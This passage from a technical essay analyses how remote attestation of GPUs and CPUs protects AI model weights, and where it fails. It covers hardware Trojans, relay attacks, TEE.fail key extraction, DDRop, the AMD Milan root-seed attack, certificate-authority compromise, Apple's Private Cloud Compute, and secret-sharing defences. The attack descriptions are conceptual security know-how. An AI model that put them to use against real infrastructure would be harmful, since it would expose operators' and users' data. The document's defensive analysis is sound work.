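$$\frac{P(T \mid V)}{P(\text{no } T \mid V)} = \frac{P(V \mid T)}{P(V \mid \text{no } T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{no } T)}$$

If a chip with a Trojan is as likely to produce a valid report as a clean one, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. A customer who put the chance of a Trojan at 1 in 1,000 before attestation should still put it there after a million valid reports. For outdated firmware, the fraction is close to zero, because a GPU with old firmware would almost certainly fail a properly configured check.

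| Problem | Can the report still be valid? |
|---|---|
| Counterfeit chip without a certified key | No |
| Firmware that NVIDIA never approved, on an honest die | No |
| Genuine firmware older than the customer accepts | No |
| Undiscovered flaw in genuine firmware | Yes |
| Circuits that differ from the design | Yes |
| Second copy of the key on another machine | Yes |
| GPU in a different building or country | Yes |
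| Job running on a different GPU | Yes |

The first three rows cover the problems customers are most likely to face, so attestation is well worth using. The last four matter to a customer who distrusts the manufacturer or the operator.

### A chip with a Trojan and genuine firmware

Suppose a foundry has weakened a GPU's random number generator with the dopant change that Becker and colleagues designed, and has changed nothing else. The factory then provisions the chip normally.

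At start-up, genuine boot code loads genuine firmware. The attestation key depends on the fused secret and the firmware, neither of which the foundry changed, so the GPU computes the same key that a clean die with that secret would. NVIDIA has had no reason to revoke the certificates. The 64 records contain hashes of components such as firmware and configuration settings, and all match the published values. The verifier reports success, and the customer sends the weights over a link whose keys the foundry may be able to guess.

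Adding a 65th record for the circuits would not solve this. A hash covers bits that the chip can read, and a chip cannot read its own dopants. It could report the output of a sensor, but the foundry would also have made the sensor.

A more ambitious foundry could also make the die report false firmware measurements. NVIDIA publishes the expected measurements, so the die could run different firmware and sign the published values. All 64 measurements would fit in about three kilobytes, at 48 bytes per hash. The signature would still be valid because the chip would be signing with its own certified key.

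On an uncompromised die, attestation rules out altered firmware from anyone except those who control NVIDIA's signing keys. An attacker who could install such firmware would not need to alter the silicon.

### Which machine answered

The verifier receives only a signature, and anyone who copied the identity key during manufacture can produce a valid one on a laptop. Even if the key exists only in the GPU, the verifier doesn't know where the GPU is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation requires trust in the vendor's keys and gives no evidence of physical location. It proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in its memory timing, which requires no vendor key, and adding evidence of its place on the network. This could help expose a swapped GPU, but not a changed random number generator, which would not affect memory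 timing.

Response time can put an upper limit on a machine's distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a machine that answers a fresh nonce within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. That might be enough to tell which continent the machine is on, but not whether it is in a guarded data center or a rented warehouse across the street. The limit also applies to whoever holds the key, who may not have the GPU.

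A signed report doesn't by itself prove that the GPU that signed it is the one that will run the job. In a *relay attack*, an attacker's machine passes the verifier's request to a genuine machine and returns the genuine answer as its own. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the genuine machine signs it.

Relay attacks affect processors as well as GPUs. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems'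 Contrast.

Asad and colleagues describe a common method in which a protected virtual machine puts a hash of its connection key in its attestation report. The verifier checks the hash against the key it received and, if they match, concludes that the connection ends inside that virtual machine. Sardar's results suggest that a matching hash is not enough to show this.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a test of whether two protected programs are running on the same machine. Each program derives a key that depends on the machine. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other tries to decrypt it, but decryption fails if the programs are on different machines. This should stop a simple relay, but a thief who extracted the secret behind those keys could presumably derive the same keys on another machine.

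For GPUs, *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts NVIDIA's report inside the report from the server's Intel processor, so that the processor's signature covers both. TDX is Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP. The signature links the GPU's report to a particular protected virtual machine, whose software is supposed to have checked the attached GPU. The design also requires later requests from that virtual machine to come from the same IP address, though an operator who controls the network can route traffic through any address it owns. Nesting the reports is an improvement, but it makes the link between the GPU and the job depend on the processor's attestation key.

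### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

In the October 2025 TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Purdue obtained the private key that an Intel processor uses to certify its own attestation keys. The processor's machine had the status "UpToDate", which means that Intel's attestation treated it as fully trusted and fully patched. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000, largely from second-hand parts, and cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of setup.

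With that key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer, even one with no hardware protection. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a host for Jupyter programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran unprotected.

The attack worked without extracting a key from the GPU because the borrowed GPU report was genuine. An honest virtual machine would have checked its own GPU, but the forged processor report described a virtual machine that did not exist. The same forgery would defeat nested reports, since the attacker could place any genuine GPU report inside a false processor report.

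Chuang and colleagues also obtained the master key of Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its data private by storing the same key in the protected memory of every validating machine. Breaking a single machine therefore exposed the whole network. A company that gives every attested server the same model key would face the same risk.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), like Intel's notice, treats physical attacks as out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations, although the researchers had also attacked its newest server processors. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory.

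The vendors have a fair point, because both had excluded such attacks in advance, but many customers use attestation precisely because they don't trust the machine's operator. As Asad and colleagues describe it, the customer distrusts the cloud company as the software administrator but trusts it as the physical host, and these are usually the same company. A customer who rents from strangers, as on some decentralised computing networks, has little basis for trusting the physical host.

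The equipment has since become cheaper. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts that an attacker can install in one brief visit. On an Intel server, they got a valid report for a virtual machine containing a backdoor, with the measurement of a legitimate one. The processor itself signed the false measurement, so they didn't need to steal a key. They list data-center staff and anyone who handles the server in transit as possible attackers. A server attacked during shipping would thus pass attestation even though its later operator could not trust it.

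Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a machine is and accepting only specific processors in secure locations. Some projects already do this. Rezabek and colleagues (2026) study how cloud providers could supply evidence of which machines they host.

### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, called Milan, were the first with SEV-SNP. AMD had learned from earlier generations, in which each chip signed its reports with one fixed key, so an attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract that key and then claim to be running the latest firmware.

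SEV-SNP therefore gives each firmware version its own signing key. The chip starts from a random *root seed* in its fuses and hashes it repeatedly. If $s_{255}$ is the root seed and $H$ is a hash function, the value for version $v$ is

$$s_v = H(s_{v+1}) = H^{255-v}(s_{255})$$

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies $H$. The chip's fixed boot code does the hashing, passes on only the value for the installed version, and locks the root seed. The signing key comes from that value.

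For example, version 10 gets the seed after 245 hashes and version 11 gets it after 244. Firmware with version 11's value can hash it once more to get version 10's, which AMD allows on purpose. Going the other way would require reversing the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that, so an attacker who breaks version 10 cannot sign as version 11. Milan applies this scheme in turn to three updatable layers: the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode.

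The security depends entirely on the chain running in one direction and the attacker entering it partway down. Someone with the root seed starts at the top and can compute every version's value by hashing forwards, so the separation fails even if the hash function is perfect. Covering all three layers takes fewer than 800 hashes, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root seed from a Milan processor. With the seed, the attacker could sign valid reports for any firmware version, including versions the chip had never run. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to install older firmware, both of which SEV-SNP's threat model already grants to the attacker. Unlike TEE.fail, it does not require physical access to the server.

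Each Milan chip has its own seed, so an attacker has to repeat the attack for every chip. But one chip's seed is enough to deceive any customer who accepts reports from any genuine Milan processor. A previous owner or administrator who extracted the seed before a server was sold could also keep impersonating that server afterwards.

AMD responded separately to the two parts of the attack. The first part runs unauthorised firmware on the security processor. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes this part as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and it does not work on newer firmware. The second part exploits missing write protection on the fuses. According to Shen and Qin, AMD replied in April 2026 that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the second part depends on the first, which uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

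AMD's conclusion doesn't follow, although it is right about the dependence. The hash chain exists to protect customers from an attacker who reinstalls old, flawed firmware. A fix in newer firmware does not stop that attacker, who can install the old version, extract the seed and then sign as the newest version. A customer who requires up-to-date firmware would then receive a forged report showing the required version. Asad and colleagues are milder, noting that AMD had patched the first part and that the key derivation was sound, but they too count it as a real failure of the trust anchor.

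Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction only on Milan, but newer attacks suggest that reports can also be forged on newer chips or without stolen seeds. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP, in which a malicious host can read protected memory or forge valid reports.

None of these attacks recovered a secret from an NVIDIA GPU. If one did, the consequences would be similar, because the attestation key depends only on the fused secret and on firmware measurements that an attacker could look up. An attacker with the device identity key wouldn't need to calculate the attestation key, because they could sign a certificate for any attestation key they chose.

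### The vendor's certificate authority

An attacker who steals an authority's signing key can certify keys for chips that don't exist, because the verifier accepts any key with a valid certificate. Extracting one chip's secret only lets the attacker impersonate that chip.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU's attestation key | Sign as that GPU with one firmware version | New firmware, and verifiers that reject the old |
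| One GPU's identity key | Sign as that GPU with any firmware | Revoking that GPU's identity |
| Provisioner's | Certify GPUs that do not exist | New certificates for every GPU it certified |
| Model authority's | Create false provisioners for that model | New certificates for the whole model |
| Root's | Create false authorities for any model | A new root in every verifier, and new certificates below it |

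NVIDIA also controls the keys that sign the expected measurements and the revocation responses. Someone with the measurement key could add altered firmware to the approved list, but would also need NVIDIA's firmware signing key to run it on an honest GPU. The revocation key could be used to hide a revocation or make good GPUs appear revoked. NVIDIA therefore certifies the chips, publishes the values they should report and decides which certificates remain valid, although it describes attestation as independent confirmation that a system is authentic. Asad and colleagues likewise write that AMD's SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one".

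AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules and uses it only to sign one lower authority for each processor family. This is good practice because a key that rarely signs can stay offline. But AMD probably has other secrets to protect. A verifier can send AMD's certificate service a chip's identifier and firmware version and get back a certificate for the matching key without the chip taking part. AMD must therefore be able to find the public key for any firmware version on any chip. Three firmware layers with 256 possible versions each give almost 17 million combinations per chip, so AMD probably computes the keys when needed from a stored secret instead of listing them all in advance. If so, a thief who copied that store could impersonate every chip in it without using the Milan attack.

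AMD also offers cloud providers a signing key that is derived from seeds AMD keeps and doesn't identify the individual chip. With this key, customers can't tell which machine they are using, so they can't apply the remedy that Chuang and colleagues recommend, which is to accept only specific processors.

The web had a failure of this kind in 2011, when an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Honest websites could move to another authority, but owners of NVIDIA GPUs would have no such option, because a verifier that removed NVIDIA's root would reject every genuine GPU along with the fakes.

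After DigiNotar, browser makers began to require *certificate transparency*, under which authorities record the certificates they issue in logs that anyone can search. A chip vendor could do the same, and verifiers could refuse any chip whose certificate was not in the log. A false certificate would then be visible, and an auditor could compare the number of entries with the number of chips made. The vendor would have to reveal roughly how many chips it had produced, which may be one reason to resist. The log wouldn't expose a copied key, because the copy uses the real chip's certificate.

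### What revocation can repair

Revocation works best when the chip's root secret is safe. In 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker with administrator access load malicious microcode. AMD released updates, and a protected virtual machine can confirm from the attestation report that its host has the fix, so customers could refuse unpatched machines and keep using the same chips. After a root seed leaks, the report no longer shows whether the fix is present, because anyone with the seed can sign a report that lists any version.

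A vendor can also recover from the theft of an authority key if the chips' own keys are safe. It can revoke the provisioner and have a new one sign certificates for the same public keys. To do this, the vendor would need a reliable list of genuine public keys from before the theft and a way to deliver the new certificates to GPUs already in data centers. Until the new certificates arrived, customers who check for revocation would have to stop using the affected GPUs. If the revoked provisioner had certified 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, $3 billion of hardware would sit idle, so the vendor would be under pressure to delay revocation.

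When a single chip's identity key leaks, the vendor can revoke it and lose the use of only that chip, but someone has to notice the leak first. A thief who only signs reports leaves no trace on the real chip, and each report looks normal to the customer who receives it. The vendor might notice the same identity in two places at once, but only if verifiers share what they see. With DDRop there is no leaked key to revoke. If the vendor learned which server the attacker had used, it could still revoke that processor's certificate, but the attacker could move the device to another server.

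Revocation checks also have to reach the vendor. A verifier on a rented server sends its request through a network that the suspected host controls. The host cannot forge the vendor's signed answer, but it can block the request. If the verifier continues without an answer, a thief can easily get around revocation. For valuable weights, it is better for the verifier to stop, although any network failure can then halt the work. A customer can avoid some of these interruptions by running the verifier on their own premises.

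If the vendor issues a false certificate, or a government compels it to, revocation offers no protection because the vendor also decides whether to revoke the certificate.

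## Dividing trust among several chips, vendors and owners

A vendor that certifies its own chips and decides which certificates to revoke can deceive customers without anyone else's help. One response is to involve more parties, so that no company can do this alone. Apple has tried this approach at scale with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac.

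### Apple's own servers

PCC started in 2024 on servers that Apple built around its own chips. A server, or *node*, has to read a request to answer it. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) points out that no cryptographic protocol can force the node to delete the request afterwards. Deletion depends on the node's software, which in turn depends on the hardware it runs on.

Apple therefore checks each node before certifying it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the sequence:

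1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of the node's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. It seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. At the data center, several Apple teams revalidate the server by comparing data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for keys rooted in the UID of the node's Secure Enclave. Users' devices send nothing to a node without a valid certificate.

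Images of components can reveal a swapped part or an extra chip on the circuit board, but ordinary images would not show altered transistors inside a die. The separate teams and the observer make it harder for a dishonest employee to get a false node certified. They give less assurance about Apple itself, which designed both the chips and the procedure.

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might still get a few altered nodes past these checks, so it also tries to stop the attacker from choosing a victim. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and the load balancer that assigns nodes receives nothing that identifies the sender. If an attacker controls one node in 10,000 and the load balancer spreads the work evenly, that node gets about one in 10,000 requests from random users. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that this also reduces the damage from hardware that leaks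 data.

It doesn't help against a change to the masks, which would put the same Trojan in every node. It also doesn't protect the model's weights. Every node that runs the model needs them, so an attacker can get them from any altered node, regardless of whose requests it receives.

### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists the hardware as NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan root-of-trust chip. Apple still decides which software may run.

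Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two measures against supply-chain attacks. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. For any component that an attacker could use to extract user data, Apple bases software attestation on at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, ranks cloud AI systems on four levels and reserves the highest for those with defenses of this kind.

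Append-only ledgers usually rely on a tree of hashes. Each entry has a hash, and each pair of neighbouring hashes is hashed again:

$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

The hashing continues up to a single root hash, which outsiders can store. Changing or removing an entry later changes the root, so the outsiders will notice. Proving that a particular machine is in a ledger of 100,000 takes 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

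A customer's device that requires a ledger entry would reject a GPU from outside the fleet, even one with a valid NVIDIA certificate. But the ledger, like a certificate log, would not reveal that an identity key had been copied. An altered die would also have a valid entry if it was already in the server when Apple registered the server.

Apple has not said which two roots attest to which component. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* describes Titan as sitting in front of the flash memory that holds a machine's start-up code. One plausible arrangement is that Titan checks firmware from outside while Intel's or NVIDIA's own root measures it from inside.

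Apple promised more detail in an update to its PCC Security Guide later in 2026. *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, a page from the tracking service ConductAtlas, dates the latest recorded version to August 14, and ConductAtlas had found no newer version by October 21. The recorded table of contents covers topics such as hardware integrity and request routing but has no chapter named for Google Cloud. Outsiders therefore have only Apple's short description of how the two roots work together. Apple also said in June that the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

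### A forged report and a leaking die

A second root of trust makes it harder to forge a report about software. It does not protect readable data on a die that leaks. Suppose that each of two vendors' chips has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, and that the two risks are independent. If a false report has to get past both chips, both must fail:

$$P(\text{forged}) = 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

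That is 0.01 percent. But if both chips hold the data in plaintext, either one can leak it:

$$P(\text{exposed}) = 1 - (1 - 0.01)^2 = 0.0199$$

If two chips hold plaintext and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1.99 percent, about twice the risk with one chip. If only one chip holds plaintext, the risk to the plaintext is 1 percent, regardless of how many other chips sign the attestation report.

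PCC on Google Cloud is closer to the 1.99 percent case. A request presumably passes in readable form through the protected virtual machine on the Intel processor and then through the NVIDIA GPU. On Apple's own servers, a single chip does both jobs. If all these chips were equally risky, the move would have made forged software much less likely and a leaking die about twice as likely. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) makes the same point without numbers, noting that the new deployment also adds vendors, firmware and supply chains that users must trust.

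Press coverage has blurred this. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that compromising one vendor is not enough to break the chain of verification, which is a fair reading of Apple's description. It also repeats a claim that such a system gives cryptographic proof that no operator can reach the data at any point, but attestation can't prove that about a die whose circuits nobody has checked. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Apple uses control across several vendors to minimise trust "even in the hardware supplier". This is true of trusting the supplier to report what software is running, but the supplier's die still handles the plaintext.

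Even the 0.01 percent figure holds only if both roots check the same component. In TEE.fail, a forged Intel report and a borrowed NVIDIA report passed together because neither report verified the other's contents.

### What an owner's signature adds

Attestation tells a customer who made a chip but not who has it now. The difference matters because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it, cloud providers too must be trusted to secure the hardware against physical attack. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the owner vouch for each machine:

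1. The owner verifies the vendor's evidence for a machine and reads the chip identifier from it, a number unique to that processor.
2. The owner signs a certificate containing the identifier.
3. A customer runs the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the vendor's evidence matches the one in the owner's certificate.

An attacker who forges reports with a key stolen from their own server, as in TEE.fail, would fail the last check because the vendor's certificate links the stolen key to that server's identifier, which no reputable cloud company has signed. The owner can also revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip vendor.

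In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds with Intel's TDX. The design works with protected environments from Intel, AMD and Arm, though Sakurai tested Arm's in an emulator because no production hardware existed yet. The design doesn't cover GPUs. An owner could presumably sign a GPU's identity the same way, but the customer would still need evidence that the job runs on that GPU.

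In a similar scheme from Intel, an endorsement is a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). The customer can learn who owns the machine without relying on the attestation service or on data the machine reports about itself. According to Sakurai, Intel's scheme is limited to SGX and TDX. AMD's signing key for cloud providers also shows which company runs a machine, but AMD issues it only to registered providers.

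Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who reach the owner's machines, including through a compromised supply chain, and makes the owner responsible for what it buys. If a worker at the test house copied a processor's root secret, and a cloud company later bought and endorsed the processor, the worker's forged reports would carry the endorsed identifier and pass both checks. Sakurai suggests that owners reset such secrets at deployment where the hardware allows it, as some Intel processors do, and lists resettable identifiers as future work. Neither the endorsement nor a reset would affect a Trojan in the die.

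Owner endorsement also undoes part of the benefit of memory encryption, because the customer again relies on the data center's operator, this time to guard the building. This seems acceptable, because a customer who still runs the vendor's attestation is little worse off if the operator lies than they would be with no endorsement.

A customer who distrusts the owner could rely on several witnesses instead. Several independent organisations jointly manage the Proof of Cloud Alliance's signed registry, which links chip identifiers to physical locations. Members may visit a machine to witness it, and a new entry needs a majority vote. Sakurai objects that this is slow, expensive and dependent on a central database. Those are good reasons for a company to sign for its own fleet instead, but doing so doesn't help a customer who distrusts that company.

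### Keys spread over several chips

Extra roots and endorsements still leave each secret on one chip. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli et al., 2017) presents Myst, a device that spreads a private key across chips from different makers so that no chip ever holds all of it.

With three chips, each chip $i$ draws its own secret $x_i$ and publishes $Y_i = g^{x_i}$. The joint public key is the product:

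$$Y = Y_1 Y_2 Y_3 = g^{x_1 + x_2 + x_3}$$

The matching private key is the sum of the three secrets, and no chip ever computes that sum. If the third chip received $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ before publishing its own value, it could pick a number $z$ and publish $g^z / (Y_1 Y_2)$. The joint public key would then be $g^z$, and only the third chip would hold the private key, $z$. To prevent this, each chip first publishes a hash of its $Y_i$ and reveals $Y_i$ only after all three hashes are published.

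To encrypt a message $m$, the sender picks a random $r$ and sends $g^r$ and $mY^r$. Each chip raises $g^r$ to its own secret. Multiplying the three results gives

$$(g^r)^{x_1} (g^r)^{x_2} (g^r)^{x_3} = Y^r$$

and dividing $mY^r$ by this recovers $m$.

One honest chip with a sound random number generator is enough to keep the key secret. If each of the three chips has an independent 1 percent chance of being bad, the chance that all three are bad is one in a million. However, any one chip can block decryption by not responding. A scheme that needs only two of the three chips would tolerate one unresponsive chip, but two bad chips could then steal the key, which raises the risk of theft to about 300 in a million.

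Mavroudis and colleagues built a prototype with more than a hundred tamper-resistant processors and reported less than 1 percent computing overhead for decryption and signing. Myst would therefore be a practical way to protect a certificate authority's signing key or the master key for a company's encrypted models. It cannot protect weights in use, because the machine that combines the chips' results obtains $m$. If $m$ is a model key and that machine is an accelerator, one die again holds both the key and the plaintext.

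### Checking an untrusted chip's answers

Another approach uses a trusted chip to check the work of an untrusted one. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) pairs a fast chip from an advanced but untrusted factory with a slow one from an older, trusted factory. The fast chip computes the answer and a mathematical proof that it is correct, and the slow chip checks the proof. For some computations, a pair using a 7-nanometre untrusted process and a 350-nanometre trusted one matched or beat a trusted chip doing all the work.

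Their examples came from number theory and cryptography, but matrix multiplication, the main job of an AI accelerator, is also easy to check. The trusted chip picks a secret random vector $r$ and computes $r^\top W$ once for a weight matrix $W$. When the accelerator is given an input $x$ and returns $y$, the trusted chip tests whether

$$r^\top y = (r^\top W)\, x$$

If $y$ equals $Wx$, the two sides are equal. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, computing $y$ takes about 16.8 million multiplications, and the check takes 8,192. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime near $2^{32}$, a wrong answer has about a one in four billion chance of passing. The accelerator must not have access to $r$, since it could then construct a wrong answer that passes. The method also needs exact whole-number arithmetic, so it doesn't apply directly to the rounded numbers that accelerators normally use.

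A checker of this kind would catch a sabotaged multiplier, which a GuardNN signature would not. But it doesn't provide secrecy, because a die can return the right answer and a valid proof while copying every weight it handles.

The checker could still make leaking harder if it were the die's only connection to the outside. When there is only one correct output, a die that hides weights in its output fails the check. The Trojan would then have to leak them through timing, power use or radio emissions, which are slower or require someone nearby. The check works only if the die cannot set any random values itself, including those used to pick the next word of a reply.

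Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom (2019) uses the same check and also hides the user's data from the GPU. A protected processor adds a random mask $u$ to the input and sends $x + u$ to the GPU. The GPU returns $W(x + u)$, and the processor subtracts $Wu$, which it has computed in advance, to get $Wx$. Slalom ran image-recognition networks 4 to 11 times faster than the protected processor did alone.

The GPU receives only random-looking inputs, so even a leaking GPU would not expose the user's data. But the GPU still needs the weights in readable form. The speed figures also exclude the work of preparing the masks. Each mask can be used only once, and computing $Wu$ for it takes as much arithmetic as the multiplication it protects.

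### Splitting a neural network between vendors

*Secret sharing* hides the weights as well. The owner splits every number into two random-looking shares that add up to it. With arithmetic modulo 100, a weight of 7 might become 52 and 55, which add up to 107 and leave a remainder of 7. The two shares go to chips from different vendors. Either share alone could belong to any number from 0 to 99.

Adding two hidden numbers is easy, because each chip adds its own shares. To multiply $x$ by $y$, the chips use a method that Donald Beaver published in 1991. They need shares of three numbers prepared beforehand: random values $a$ and $b$, and their product $c$. The chips exchange enough to reveal $e = x - a$ and $f = y - b$, which disclose nothing because $a$ and $b$ are random. Then

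$$xy = (a + e)(b + f) = c + eb + fa + ef$$

Each chip can compute its share of the right-hand side by itself, and one of them adds $ef$. Neither chip learns $x$, $y$ or the product. The same method works for whole matrices. Functions such as comparisons and exponentials need many more exchanges, and those exchanges cause much of the delay in language models.

Neither vendor is then part of the residual trust for secrecy. With the 1 percent risks used earlier, the chance of exposure is 0.01 percent, compared with 1.99 percent when both chips held plaintext.

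The calculation is slow. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported that three servers took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B. The H100 that generates 123 tokens a second with a similar model is about 37,000 times faster. In *SIGMA* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024), two machines with GPUs took 44 seconds to run Llama2-13B once, enough for a single token, excluding the time to prepare the random values. Later systems are probably faster, but they would need to improve by a factor of several hundred to hold a normal conversation.

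Splitting the weights into shares takes much less memory than encrypting them homomorphically. If each share is a 64-bit number, Llama-3-8B's weights take 64 gigabytes on each vendor's chip instead of 16 on one, so they still fit on an H100. The two chips have to come from different makers, but they can be in the same room, which keeps delays short. If a token took 3,000 exchanges, a delay of 20 microseconds each would add 0.06 seconds, while 10 milliseconds between two cities would add 30 seconds. Putting both chips in one building lets its operator attack both, so each still needs its own memory encryption and attestation.

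Someone also has to prepare $a$, $b$ and $c$. A separate *dealer* can do so quickly, as SIGMA assumes, but a dealer who colludes with either vendor can reveal everything. The two chips can prepare the values together instead, which takes longer.

Both PUMA and SIGMA assume that every party follows the protocol and at most tries to learn from what it sees. This assumption covers a Trojan that copies data, but not one that sends false messages. False messages could corrupt the answer or, in some protocols, cause errors that reveal information. Protocols that withstand them attach a check to every shared value and are even slower. Today a company could reasonably pay to run a short, very sensitive calculation this way, but doing the same for a chatbot is not yet practical.

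### Vendors with the same suppliers

Multiplying 1 percent by 1 percent is valid only if the two chips fail independently. Let $p$ be each chip's risk and $\beta$ the share of it that comes from a cause common to both, such as a foundry that alters both designs. The chance that both are bad is then roughly

$$P(\text{both}) \approx \beta p + (1 - \beta)^2 p^2$$

With $p$ at 1 percent, even a small overlap dominates the result:

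| Share of risk in common | Both chips bad | At least one bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 percent | 1.99 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.02 percent | 1.98 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.11 percent | 1.89 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.50 percent | 1.50 percent |
| All | 1.00 percent | 1.00 percent |

The middle column applies to secret sharing and to reports that need two roots. A 10 percent overlap makes both about eleven times weaker than simple multiplication suggests. The right-hand column applies when both chips hold plaintext. In that case, a common supplier slightly reduces the risk because fewer separate things can go wrong.

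Accelerator vendors share many suppliers. TSMC makes the main dies of NVIDIA's and AMD's data-center GPUs and of Google's TPUs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. If two vendors leave the memory in their packages unencrypted, a memory maker that supplies both could collect both shares of every weight. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the software that turns a circuit description into a layout, and an altered version of it could add the same Trojan to competing chips.

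Roots of trust can share parts too. Google's Titanium architecture uses Caliptra to identify each silicon package, and AMD has committed to Caliptra for its server chips. Two such roots would have certificates from different companies but could contain the same flaw.

Compromising one vendor's chips doesn't necessarily compromise another's, even if the same foundry makes both. To defeat a computation split between NVIDIA and AMD, someone at TSMC would have to alter two unrelated layouts, and chips from both altered batches would have to end up running the same job. A bribed engineer who works on only one of the two designs probably couldn't arrange this, so the overlap $\beta$ is close to zero for a user who fears individual employees. It could be large for a user who fears a state, because a government with power over all of TSMC might be able to arrange it.

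The same government may also have power over vendors that share no supplier. Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American. InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, asking what would happen to PCC's guarantees if Google had to comply with a government request that Apple did not. The Confidential Computing Consortium reports that Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute argued at the 2026 summit that an organisation can own its models, keys and cryptography and still have no control at the silicon layer.

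Secret sharing could use two chips that the customer trusts only moderately, as long as their makers would not cooperate. Vendors from rival countries are probably the most independent, since a chip maker in the United States and one in China are unlikely to pool their shares of a customer's weights. Export rules make such a pairing hard to buy, and chips from different makers may still come from the same factory. In 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020.
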